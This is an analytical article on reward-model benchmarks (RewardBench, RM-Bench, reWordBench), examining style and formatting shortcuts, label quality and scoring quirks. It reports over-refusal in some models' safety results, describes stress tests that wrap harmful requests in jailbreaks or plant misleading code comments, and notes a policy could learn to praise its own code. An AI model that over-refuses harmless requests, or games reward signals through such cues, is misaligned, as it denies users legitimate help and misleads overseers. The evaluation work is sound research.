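| Mistral-7B reward model | 97.8% | 50.7% | 90.0% | 32.8% | 29.3% | 57.4% | 30.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 95.8% | 49.6% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 53.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 35.5% | 62.9% | 58.0% | 75.4% | 65.2% | 48.9% | 60.9% |

ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B have the same score on Chat and differ by two points on Natural, but they differ by more than 35 points on Neighbor and GPTInst.

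Some of the low scores are within the range of chance. Neighbor has 134 pairs, so the standard error near 50% is 4.3 points, and Starling's 31.3% is more than four standard errors below 50%. Its 39.1% on GPTInst is only about two standard errors below, and its 47.8% on the 46 Manual pairs is consistent with guessing. Zephyr-7B-Gemma's 17.4% on GPTInst (16 of 92 pairs) is more than six standard errors below.

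### Why difficulty alone doesn't explain them

Lambert and colleagues suggest that most reward models have trouble detecting a slight change in the subject of a question. But difficulty alone would only lower accuracy towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, so Zephyr-7B-Gemma's 17.4% on GPTInst probably means it relies on a cue that favours the wrong answer.

Results on the Reasoning section are another reason to doubt that small differences are the problem. Many of its code pairs consist of a correct program and a buggy version that differs by only one or two tokens. Starling-RM-34B got 87 to 95% of these right, depending on the programming language. It did far worse on Neighbor, where one answer can be a single number and the other a two-sentence explanation. Judging code and instruction following are different skills, so this comparison isn't decisive, but it shows that a reward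 model can detect small differences when the wrong answer isn't more polished.

LLM judges offer a more direct test, because a researcher can change what the judge attends to without changing the model or the pairs. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on Neighbor when Zeng and colleagues simply asked it to pick the better output. Its score rose to 78.7% when they added general rules to the prompt, telling it to check whether an output carries out the instruction before considering qualities such as level of detail. The rules contained no information about any particular pair, so GPT-4 could already find the flaw in many of the pairs it had been getting wrong, but had given it too little weight. The same rules raised ChatGPT's score only from 17.9% to 19.4%, though its scores are low partly because the researchers had selected pairs it got wrong.

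The Qwen models show the reverse pattern. The smallest one ordered only 9 of the 100 easiest Chat pairs correctly, which means it gave Alpaca's answer a higher implicit reward than GPT-4 Turbo's in the other 91. Yet it scored 75.4% on Neighbor, more than twice as high as Starling-RM-34B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. Its scores are probably higher for some feature that answers written by weaker models share, which lowers its accuracy on Chat and raises it on Neighbor. A better understanding of instructions is a less likely explanation.

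Lambert and colleagues also rescored 14 DPO models without the reference model, using only the probability that the trained model gives to each answer. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, this raised accuracy on Chat from 57.3% to 88.0% and lowered it on Chat Hard from 70.2% to 41.1%. The two other Qwen models tested changed in the same way. The trained model's parameters stayed the same, so changing the scoring formula was enough to improve accuracy on one section while reducing it on the other. However, the other 11 models lost accuracy on both sections, and Qwen's developers had not clearly documented which reference model they used. Using the wrong reference makes scores unreliable, although in tests by Lambert and colleagues it only lowered accuracy to about chance.

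### What the filter and the subsets leave open

The filter that Zeng and colleagues applied could lower scores even without a recognisable surface cue. If a judge's errors were random, the pairs it got wrong would form a set on which it scores badly, but a different judge would do as well there as anywhere else. The reward models took no part in the filtering, so their scores below 50% mean that they share errors with ChatGPT. A common preference for polished answers is the obvious explanation, but the shared errors could also come from other sources, such as questions that language models in general tend to misread.

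AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for simulating RLHF, includes two early reward models trained on different preference labels. The one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9% on Neighbor, and the one trained on labels from people scored 38.1%. The language models' labels seem to have passed on more of the shared errors, but the human labels didn't prevent them.

A preference for polished answers also doesn't fully explain these models' errors. StableLM-Zephyr-3B, another DPO model, scored 81.3% on Neighbor and 18.5% on GPTInst, and several others show a similar split. That preference alone would have lowered both scores. The rejected answers in Neighbor may stray further from the topic because they reply to instructions found by search, whereas GPT-4 designed the GPTInst instructions so that correct answers to them would resemble correct answers to the original instructions. A reward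 model that penalises off-topic answers but favours ChatGPT's style would then produce this split, though neither paper tested this explanation.

RewardBench can't measure how large such a preference is, because the prompts, the writers and the size of the quality gap all change between Chat and Chat Hard. In the two-number model, Starling's 31.3% on Neighbor means the shortcut effect is larger than the content signal on those pairs, but that score isn't enough to estimate either one separately.

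### Whether the labels are wrong

Scores far below chance could also come from a benchmark with many wrong labels. To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues had two team members who had not curated the set annotate each of 80 randomly drawn LLMBar pairs. The two agreed on 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 Natural ones. If annotators err independently, the 95% agreement on Adversarial pairs implies that each is wrong about 2.6% of the time. A perfect reward model would score 31.3% on Neighbor only if 69% of the labels were wrong.

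Some judges also agree with the labels most of the time. GPT-4 scored 85.4% on Neighbor and 89.7% on GPTInst with the best prompt Zeng and colleagues tried, which would be very unlikely if most of the labels were wrong.

A stronger objection is that the labels reflect one strict standard. The annotators were researchers on the same project, and they were asked to choose the output that better follows the instruction. In one GPTInst pair, the prompt asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means. The chosen answer interprets it as dealing with smaller tasks before larger ones, while the rejected answer explains the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry". A user who had misremembered the phrase might well find the rejected answer more useful. In a GPTOut pair, the user asks for a nickname. The chosen answer asks for more information, and the rejected answer suggests "Nickname". The labels are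 consistent with their standard, but ordinary users might agree with a reward model on some of the pairs that LLMBar counts as errors.

### The overall score

In the 2024 paper, the overall RewardBench score is a weighted average. The four sections have equal weight, and a fifth section of older human preference data has half that weight, so Chat Hard makes up two ninths of the total. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4% overall, fifth among the open models. It scored 31% on Neighbor and 39% on GPTInst, which together contain 226 pairs. If it had scored 90% on both, its overall score would have been about 87.5%.

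Averaging also makes very different models look alike. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a smaller relative of the 34B model, scored 71.4% overall, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 69.8%. But Starling scored 98.0% on Chat and 45.6% on Chat Hard, while Qwen scored 57.3% and 70.2%. A developer choosing between them would learn much more from these section scores than from the 1.6-point overall difference.

The Safety section has a similar problem with refusals, but its subsets make the problem easy to see. The right answer is a refusal in about two thirds of its 740 pairs. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the right answer is to help. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ordered 93.0% of the pairs with dangerous requests correctly but only 41.6% of those with harmless prompts, which suggests that it favours refusals too broadly. Zephyr-7B-Gemma had the opposite pattern, with 25.0% and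 92.4%. Their Safety averages, 76.3% and 52.9%, don't show which kind of mistake each model makes.

### Saturation

Chat was the first section where models' scores became too close to tell them apart. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models from various developers, with half a billion to about 10 billion parameters, as reward models. All scored about 90 to 95% on Chat. The section has 358 pairs, so a score of 95% has a standard error of more than one percentage point, and much of that range could be noise.

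Chat Hard still showed differences between models that scored about the same on Chat. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 93.9% on Chat and 53.7% on Chat Hard. One built on the instruction-tuned version scored 95.3% and 68.2%, an improvement of 1.4 points on Chat and 14.5 points on Chat Hard.

The best overall scores then rose quickly, from 89.0% for ArmoRM in the 2024 paper to above 95% by 2025. A small part of this rise may come from a change in the formula. Ahrabian and colleagues average only the four main sections, which would raise ArmoRM's score to 90.8%.

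Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA concluded in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that RewardBench was "no longer relevant for evaluating recent top-performing reward models". They argued that scores above 95% leave little room for improvement without overfitting to the benchmark, and that some of its pairs contain artifacts that can favour particular models. One artifact is that right and wrong answers are formatted differently in the mathematics problems, which make up half of the Reasoning score and so an eighth of the four-section average. Another is that GPT-4 decided which answer was better in some Chat Hard pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

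The second artifact probably matters less for the total. Zeng and colleagues checked the LLMBar labels by hand, so the affected pairs are presumably the 37 from MT-Bench, which can change the four-section average by at most two points. That is still a lot when the leading models all score within five points of perfect. Sampling error at that level is about half a point, so the order of the top few models may mean little.

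A model that averages 95% across the four sections must score at least 80% on each, including Chat Hard, which rules out some simple shortcuts. A model that generally preferred the stronger writer's answer would do badly on Neighbor and GPTInst, and one that generally preferred the weaker writer's answer would do badly on Chat, as the smallest Qwen model seems to have done. The leading models may have become much better at checking answers against instructions. They may also have learned from training data that overlaps with the benchmark, and accuracy on the same 2,985 pairs isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

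## RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to measure how strongly style affects a reward model's ranking. Unlike RewardBench, it changes the style of the answers while keeping the prompt, and usually the writer, the same. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, each in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version. Researchers can check whether a reward model that ranks a pair correctly still does so when the wrong answer becomes longer or better formatted.

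### How the answers were made

RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote the right answers in all four domains. The researchers obtained the wrong answers in different ways:

- Chat: They took 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o answer them. They then showed GPT-4o 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence and had it insert an error into each answer. In one worked example, a sentence about the two cruciate ligaments of the knee gains a third, invented ligament. Annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error. Only 183 prompts passed.
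- Code and mathematics: GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, with some randomness. The researchers used unit tests or the known solution to pick one right and one wrong attempt.
- Safety: For 157 harmless prompts with alarming words, the right answer helps, and GPT-4o wrote the wrong one under instructions to be over-cautious. For 284 harmful prompts, the right answer refuses, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong one.

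GPT-4o tends to write long answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists, so the researchers used the original answers as the most elaborate version. For the detailed version, they asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content. The concise version is a summary of the detailed one. The table gives the average length of each version in tokens.

| Domain | Right answer: concise / detailed / Markdown | Wrong answer: concise / detailed / Markdown |
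|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

The reward model scores all six answers. Comparing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine results, which fall into three groups.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
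|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average over the three cells where the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average over the three where the wrong answer is more elaborate. For a reward model that favors length and formatting, the Easy pairs are aligned, the Normal pairs are neutral and the Hard pairs are opposed. Liu and colleagues calculate each figure separately for the four domains, then average the domains with equal weight.

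One prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a right answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer wrong answer, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66, higher than the right answer.

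### The results of October 2024

Liu and colleagues tested 36 models, and the table shows five of them. The last two are a classifier reward model, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and SteerLM-70B.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
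| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Tulu 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3% | 54.9% | 54.3% | 52.5% |

Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that state-of-the-art models reach "an average performance of only 46.6%" when style interferes, and they kept this wording in the version published at ICLR 2025. The figure is the Hard score of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average. Other models, including Nemotron-340B-Reward and SOLAR, scored higher on Hard pairs. The 20 models with the best averages happen to have a mean Hard score of 46.0%, close to the quoted figure, but their individual scores range from 33.1% to 69.4%.

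The Skywork model's overall score of 46.6% is close to chance, but its score in every domain was far from chance. On Hard pairs, it scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. These average 31%, so the model usually preferred the wrong answer in those domains. The overall score is the plain mean of four domains, so the model must have scored about 93% on Hard safety pairs.

The overall average can also hide large differences between models. The Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes averages 52.2% and SteerLM-70B averages 52.5%, but the Tulu model almost always follows style, while SteerLM-70B is close to chance on all three overall scores.

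SOLAR has the opposite bias to most models and does better when the wrong answer is more elaborate. It is a chat model trained with DPO, and Liu and colleagues used its implicit reward. Training data alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias. Another DPO model, from the Tulu series, was trained on 60,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and scored 53.6% on Easy pairs and 69.6% on Hard pairs, while a classifier reward model trained on the same dataset scored 69.2% and 49.7%.

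Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets, and the DPO model had the higher average accuracy on each, by 2 to 5 points. It was also more accurate on Normal pairs in all four comparisons, so the advantage doesn't come only from a different style preference. Scoring without the reference model lowered the DPO models' averages to between 45% and 54%. The researchers think the reference model explains the advantage. This result supports that explanation but shows only that the reference model is necessary.

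### Estimating the effect of style

The earlier check of the two-number model used only Skywork's scores. The table adds three other reward models, with the content signal c and the shortcut effect s again estimated from the Easy and Hard scores. Liu and colleagues did not fit a two-number model.

| Model | c | s | Predicted Normal | Observed Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 72% | 74.7% |
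| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 0.52 | 0.36 | 70% | 71.4% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.35 | −0.16 | 64% | 67.6% |
| Tulu 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 0.06 | 1.07 | 52% | 54.2% |

Skywork and Nemotron have similar content signals, so most of the ten-point difference between their Hard scores comes from style. SOLAR's negative s means it favours plainer answers, so its high Hard score doesn't show that it judges content better than the others. Its estimated content signal is lower than theirs.

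The predictions are all one to four points too low, and averaging over domains makes the fit look better than it is. Fitting the Skywork model's chat results alone gives c = 0.60 and s = 1.02, which predict 73% on Normal pairs against an observed 80.0%. In mathematics, c = 0.29 and s = 0.86 predict 61% against 65.9%. In safety, the model ranks nearly every pair correctly whatever the style, which shrinks the overall error and lowers the overall estimate of s to 0.66.

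The predictions are probably low partly because style affects some pairs more than others. In the two-number model, noise is equal in all three groups, but if the effect of extra length differs from prompt to prompt, the score differences vary more when the styles differ than when they match. Normal accuracy would then be higher than the other two figures imply. The estimates show the direction of a bias and its rough size compared with the content signal, but differences of a tenth or so between reward models mean little.

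Nemotron-340B is one of several reward models meant to keep content and style apart, and it scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for the concise and detailed answers. Right and wrong answers formed separate groups in safety but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. The researchers conclude that the model has trouble separating correctness from other factors. The plot is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores because it pools answers to different prompts. Still, Nemotron scored only 60.2% on Normal mathematics pairs, so much of its difficulty there is unrelated to style.

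### Does only the style change?

The rewriting changed the answers' content as well as their layout. Removing the Markdown cut the right answers in safety from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the markup could account for. In the published version of the Schrödinger example, the Markdown answer describes the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, while the plain one leaves them out. A reward model that prefers the more elaborate version may be responding partly to the extra information.

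This matters most in chat, where the label depends only on factual correctness. In one worked example, the researchers showed GPT-4o a list of alternatives to the Chrome browser, corrupted by adding the operating systems CentOS and Ubuntu. Some people might prefer a detailed list with such a mistake to a one-sentence list without it. Annotators checked whether the answers were true, but nobody asked people to choose between a long flawed answer and a short correct one. The Hard chat score therefore rests on the assumption that an error outweighs any amount of useful detail. That assumption is easier to defend for a program that fails its tests or a solution with the wrong result, where Skywork's Hard scores were even lower.

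Summarising a wrong answer can also remove its one planted error. Wrong chat answers shrink from 406 tokens to 40 on average, and Liu and colleagues describe checking the original answers but not the rewritten ones. Lost errors can't explain the low Hard scores, because concise wrong answers appear only in Easy and Normal comparisons, while the wrong answer in every Hard comparison is detailed or formatted. Lost errors probably have little effect on overall Easy scores either. If a third of the chat summaries had lost their error and a reward model ordered those pairs at random, its overall Easy score would fall by about three points.

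Later results also suggest that few summaries lost the error. When Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared right and wrong answers of the same style, their two best Bradley-Terry models scored 84.6% and 84.7% on concise pairs and 83.3% and 83.8% on detailed ones. If many summaries had lost the error, accuracy on concise pairs should have been lower. However, these figures combine all four domains, and chat is a small part of the total.

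Normal pairs aren't perfectly neutral. In chat, the detailed and formatted wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones, which hurts reward models that favour longer answers and helps those that don't. SOLAR's 82.7% on Normal chat pairs was the highest of all 36 models, and the length difference may have helped. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also found that same-style answers still differ in verbosity and complexity. It reports that reward models that combine several scores and penalise length tend to do poorly on Easy and Normal pairs, even when their Hard scores are respectable.

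In code, the Markdown version of a right answer is only about a third longer than the concise one, compared with more than ten times longer in chat, because most of the text is the program itself. Yet Skywork scored about as badly on Hard code pairs as on Hard chat pairs. This is probably because it had trouble telling right programs from wrong ones. Its average accuracy in code was only 54.5%, so even a small preference for explanation or formatting could decide which answer scored higher. The wrong programs are also separate attempts at the problem, so they can differ from the right ones in many ways besides the bug.

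The safety pairs don't test subtle differences, since one answer refuses and the other complies. For the harmful prompts, the two answers also come from different models, which RM-Bench was supposed to avoid. The safety score mostly shows whether the reward model prefers refusals only when refusing is appropriate. Because safety makes up a quarter of the overall score, a high safety score can hide a serious style bias in other domains, as it did for Skywork.

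RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model could score similarly on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons and still rely on other shortcuts. Liu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "think step by step" may be one. They also found a Tulu reward model that strongly preferred code alone to code with an explanation, the reverse of the bias the Hard comparisons are designed to catch.

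### How many prompts, and how they are weighted

The October 2024 paper gives two sizes for the chat domain, 183 prompts in the text and 129 in a table. The published chat scores fit 183. Each group has three comparisons per prompt, so 183 prompts give 549 comparisons, and 186 correct out of 549 rounds to Skywork's Hard score of 33.88%. With 129 prompts there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number of correct ones gives that percentage.

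Later researchers appear to have used the smaller set. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes RM-Bench as having 1,330 prompts to the nearest ten, which matches the total of 1,327 with 129 chat prompts but not the 1,381 with 183. Scores from Wang and colleagues allow a sharper check. The mean of their Easy, Normal and Hard scores doesn't equal their overall score, which weights the four domains equally. It does equal the average of their domain scores weighted by number of prompts, to within a few hundredths of a point for both of their best Bradley-Terry models, but only if chat has 129 prompts. Chat scores from 2024 and later ones therefore seem to come from different sets of prompts. (The mathematics count has a puzzle of its own, because the paper reports 529 pairs from 447 source problems. Either some problems supplied more than one pair or one of the numbers is wrong.)

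The check also shows that Wang and colleagues weighted every prompt equally in their Hard scores, whereas Liu and colleagues weighted every domain equally. With equal weight per prompt, mathematics and safety together make up nearly three quarters of the score and chat a tenth. Skywork's 46.6% would become about 51% if every prompt had equal weight.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also seems to weight its Hard scores by number of prompts. It reports 58.3% for InternLM2-7B and 44.6% for RM-Mistral-7B, compared with 45.1% and 34.9% in the 2024 paper. Weighting the 2024 domain scores by number of prompts would put InternLM2-7B between 54 and 60% and RM-Mistral-7B between 40 and 45%, so the change in weighting can account for the whole difference.

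### Hard scores in 2025 and 2026

The best reward models no longer score near chance on Hard pairs. The highest Hard score found is 93.5%, from the best variant in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which also scored 97.6% on Easy pairs and 96.9% on Normal pairs. It is built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the 2024 leader, and was trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The main change was the training data. The developers collected 40 million preference pairs and combined human checks with labels from language models. They also repeatedly searched for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

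| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 2024 Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA 70B, English data | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| NVIDIA 70B, multilingual data | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best variant | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |

By the two-number model's estimates, the best Skywork variant improved mostly through a stronger content signal. Its content signal is three times as large as the 2024 model's, and its style effect is about a third as large. The change in content signal alone would have given a score of about 86% on Hard pairs, compared with about 63% for the change in style effect alone.

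The other way for a reward model to get a better Hard score is to depend less on style, as the two NVIDIA models show. Wang and colleagues trained both from Llama 3.3 70B, one on English preference pairs covering general, scientific and programming questions, and the other on pairs in 13 other languages. The multilingual model scores nine points higher on Hard pairs and nearly six points lower on Easy ones, but the two models have almost equal estimated content signals and almost equal scores on Normal pairs, where the styles match.

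Wang and colleagues' results for individual cells of the grid show that length affects the English model more than formatting does. The model scored the concise right answer above the concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was detailed, and to 54.9% when it was formatted in Markdown. For the multilingual model, the figures were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%. The Markdown answers are also longer than the plain ones, so even the last drop isn't due to formatting alone.

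A recent reward model can still score poorly on Hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the 2024 Skywork preference data as the starting point for a debiasing experiment. It averaged 42.4% on Hard pairs over five training runs, slightly below the 2024 leader. The base model matters as well as the data. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA got 63.3% when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on Skywork data, and weighting by prompts probably accounts for only a few points of the difference.

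Small reward models also remain close to chance, even with the newer data. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on Hard pairs. *BIASREDUCER* tried to correct five reward models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before correction, they scored between 44.6% and 60.0% on Hard pairs, with a mean of 52.5%. One of the five was the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

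For most recent systems, only overall RM-Bench scores are available. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives an LLM judge a reusable set of evaluation instructions, reports 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter model. It lists the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model at 92.8%. An overall average of 91.5% requires at least 74.5% on Hard pairs, even if the Easy and Normal scores are perfect. An average of 70%, the level of the 2024 leader, guarantees only 10% on Hard pairs.

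## reWordBench: the same pairs with harmless changes

Unlike RM-Bench, which varies features that a reader may care about, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests changes that should not affect which answer is better. It changes pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways and compares reward models' accuracy before and after each change. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the original score depended partly on details of the text unrelated to quality.

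reWordBench tested seven classifier reward models and three open LLM judges, all from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The 28 changes

Ideally, a reward model would give an answer the same score after any change that keeps its meaning. But few such changes leave quality exactly the same. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks makes it look slightly worse, so a slightly lower score may be justified. Wu and colleagues therefore looked mainly at rankings. If both answers are wrapped in quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

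They sorted the changes into three families:

- Controlled (nine changes): Templates add text or encode the prompt. Some add ten quotation marks on each side, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle, or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Others place the chosen answer next to the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or encode the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.
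- Naturalistic (ten changes): These imitate noise in real use. A language model paraphrases the prompt and both answers, or software translates them into Spanish and back five times. Other changes replace letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, delete a word, or add typos, so that "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin anw shark".
- Domain-specific (nine changes): For Python, one change minifies both programs, which shortens variable names and removes unneeded spaces. Another adds the comment "# bad" to every line. For safety, four changes wrap a dangerous request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make chatbots drop their refusals. The remaining one is for mathematics.

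### The boxed answers in the mathematics pairs

For RewardBench's mathematics pairs, Lambert and colleagues used reference solutions as the chosen answers and incorrect solutions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 as the rejected ones. Every chosen answer has its result inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box around it, while every rejected answer gives its result under the heading "# Answer". A program could therefore score 100% on these pairs by looking only for the box.

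Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. In one pair, the right solution finds an angle of 76° and the wrong one finds 90°. After the swap, 90° is in the box and 76° is under the heading, but the reasoning stays the same. The published results for seven of the models are below.

| Model | Original pairs | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95.3% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 90.8% | 71.4% |
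| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 92.8% | 79.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (LLM judge) | 97.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 79% | 59% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 72.7% after the swap, so it used the format but also something else. If it had used only the format, the swap would have reversed every ranking and lowered its accuracy to 4.7%. Its accuracy would have stayed near 95% if it had ignored the format. The model went from right to wrong on at least 101 of the 447 mathematics pairs.

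After the swap, the models' raw scores fell for the chosen answers and rose for the rejected ones, as we would expect if the models reward the box itself. This makes it less likely that accuracy fell just because the layout was unfamiliar.

The two-number model can roughly estimate how much the flaw inflated the original score. With the format as the shortcut, scores of 95.3% and 72.7% give c ≈ 1.14 and s ≈ 0.54, which predict 87% on pairs where both answers have the same format. By this estimate, the box added about eight points to the Skywork model's score, much less than the 23-point fall.

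InternLM2-20B scores well on these pairs without relying on the box. GPT-4o's score falls by about 19 points, so a general-purpose model can have the same bias as a specialised one. Wu and colleagues attribute the bias to overfitting to the formats. Reward model training may have contributed, but language models could also have learned from ordinary mathematical text to associate boxes with correct solutions.

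The accuracy that remains after the swap may come from other cues in the pairs rather than from mathematical judgment. *AceMath* (2024) notes that human-written solutions like the chosen ones tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones, which may partly explain scores above 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) repeats a related warning that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

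That warning comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces RewardMATH, an alternative benchmark with 483 problems. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution, which removes much of the difference between human and machine writing. Each problem has nine wrong solutions instead of one. Most reward models score about 30% or lower, according to *AceMath*. Random guessing among ten solutions scores 10%, so a score of 30% is better than it looks. If the noise in each solution's score is independent, a model that picks the right solution out of ten 30% of the time would order about 73% of pairs correctly.

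### How far accuracy fell

The table shows the average of the published drops in accuracy for some of the changes, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the ten open models after each change.

| Change | Seven classifiers | Three LLM judges | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.4% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 5.0 | 3.8 | 66.2% |
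| Paraphrase | 12.2 | 12.0 | 65.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 29.6 | 32.3 | 50.8% |
| Chosen answer quoted before the prompt | 20.1 | 10.5 | 44.1% |
| Prompt in a 13-letter-shift cipher | 26.5 | 12.4 | 27.6% |
| Minified code | 4.9 | 4.2 | 62.2% |
| "# bad" on both programs | 1.5 | 2.9 | 60.4% |
| "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one | 60.6 | 55.9 | 10.4% |
| Other program appended | 54.7 | 34.0 | 12.8% |
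| Mathematics formats swapped | 10.0 | 11.7 | 52.8% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 9 points for controlled changes, 10 for naturalistic ones and 19 for domain-specific ones, with every change and every open model weighted equally. A few changes caused much of the decline. The five controlled changes that only add clutter lowered accuracy by about a point or less on average. Without the two most damaging code changes, the average decline for domain-specific changes is 9 points.

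No naturalistic change lowered a model's accuracy below 50%, though look-alike letters came close. The scores far below chance come mostly from code comments, appended code, ciphers and jailbreaks. One jailbreak lowered the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator, an LLM judge, from 90.6% to 8.2%, so the judge almost always preferred the harmful answer. But another jailbreak raised accuracy for seven of the ten open models, perhaps because a more alarming prompt makes a refusal look more appropriate.

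LLM judges were about as fragile as classifiers. Their accuracy fell less under the controlled changes, by an average of 6 points compared with 10 for classifiers, but the two groups had nearly the same average falls in the other families of changes.

Wu and colleagues also report that the best classifier on the original pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. They suggest that RewardBench may rank reward models incorrectly. Small margins weaken this argument, because the top four classifiers were within about a point of each other on the full set of pairs before any change. The published figures give 18 only if the leader is chosen separately for the pairs to which each change applies, and if one of two models tied for first on Python counts as the leader. The other, InternLM2-20B, stayed first after three of the 18 changes. In about five more of them, the new leader was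 ahead by only about a point. But some reversals were larger. On the paraphrased pairs, InternLM2-20B beat the previous leader by five points.

Some of QRM-Llama3.1-8B's starting scores are also puzzling. The model was chosen for its place in the leaderboard's top ten, yet it scored only 70.9% on the unchanged pairs. RewardBench's different way of averaging sections can't explain the model's scores of 55.3% on mathematics and 69.5% on Python. Its Python score rose to 91.5% when both programs had "# bad" on every line. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers ran the model on the original pairs, so its small falls aren't good evidence of robustness. Without QRM, the classifiers' average fall with the "# bad" comments would be 5.4 points instead of 1.5.

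### Which changes are fair tests

Code comments hurt accuracy much more when they differed between the two answers. Most models still ranked the programs well when "# bad" was added to both. But when "# bad" was added to the right program and "# good" to the wrong one, creating an opposed shortcut, eight of the ten open models fell below 50%. The comments don't change what either program does, so the labels remain correct, but ordinary answers rarely contain anything like them.

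Whether this matters depends on how a developer uses the reward model. A weakness that appears only with misleading comments may do little harm when the model scores ordinary programs. In RLHF, however, a policy could learn to praise its own code.

The appended programs are a fairer but harder test of understanding code. Each program in a pair, one right and one wrong, has the other added after it. Nothing after the original return statement runs, so both programs behave as before. A reward model has to recognise this, because the two texts contain the same code in a different order. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 14.6%, which suggests that it gave more weight to whichever program came last.

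The ciphers mostly test whether a model can decode the prompt, so a low score may not show how well the model judges answers to readable prompts. The published example of the cipher with a two-letter shift wrongly describes it as a shift of 13. Six of the seven classifiers still scored between 58 and 66% with this cipher. They may have decoded some prompts, or they may have found clues in the answers alone, like the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained without premises.

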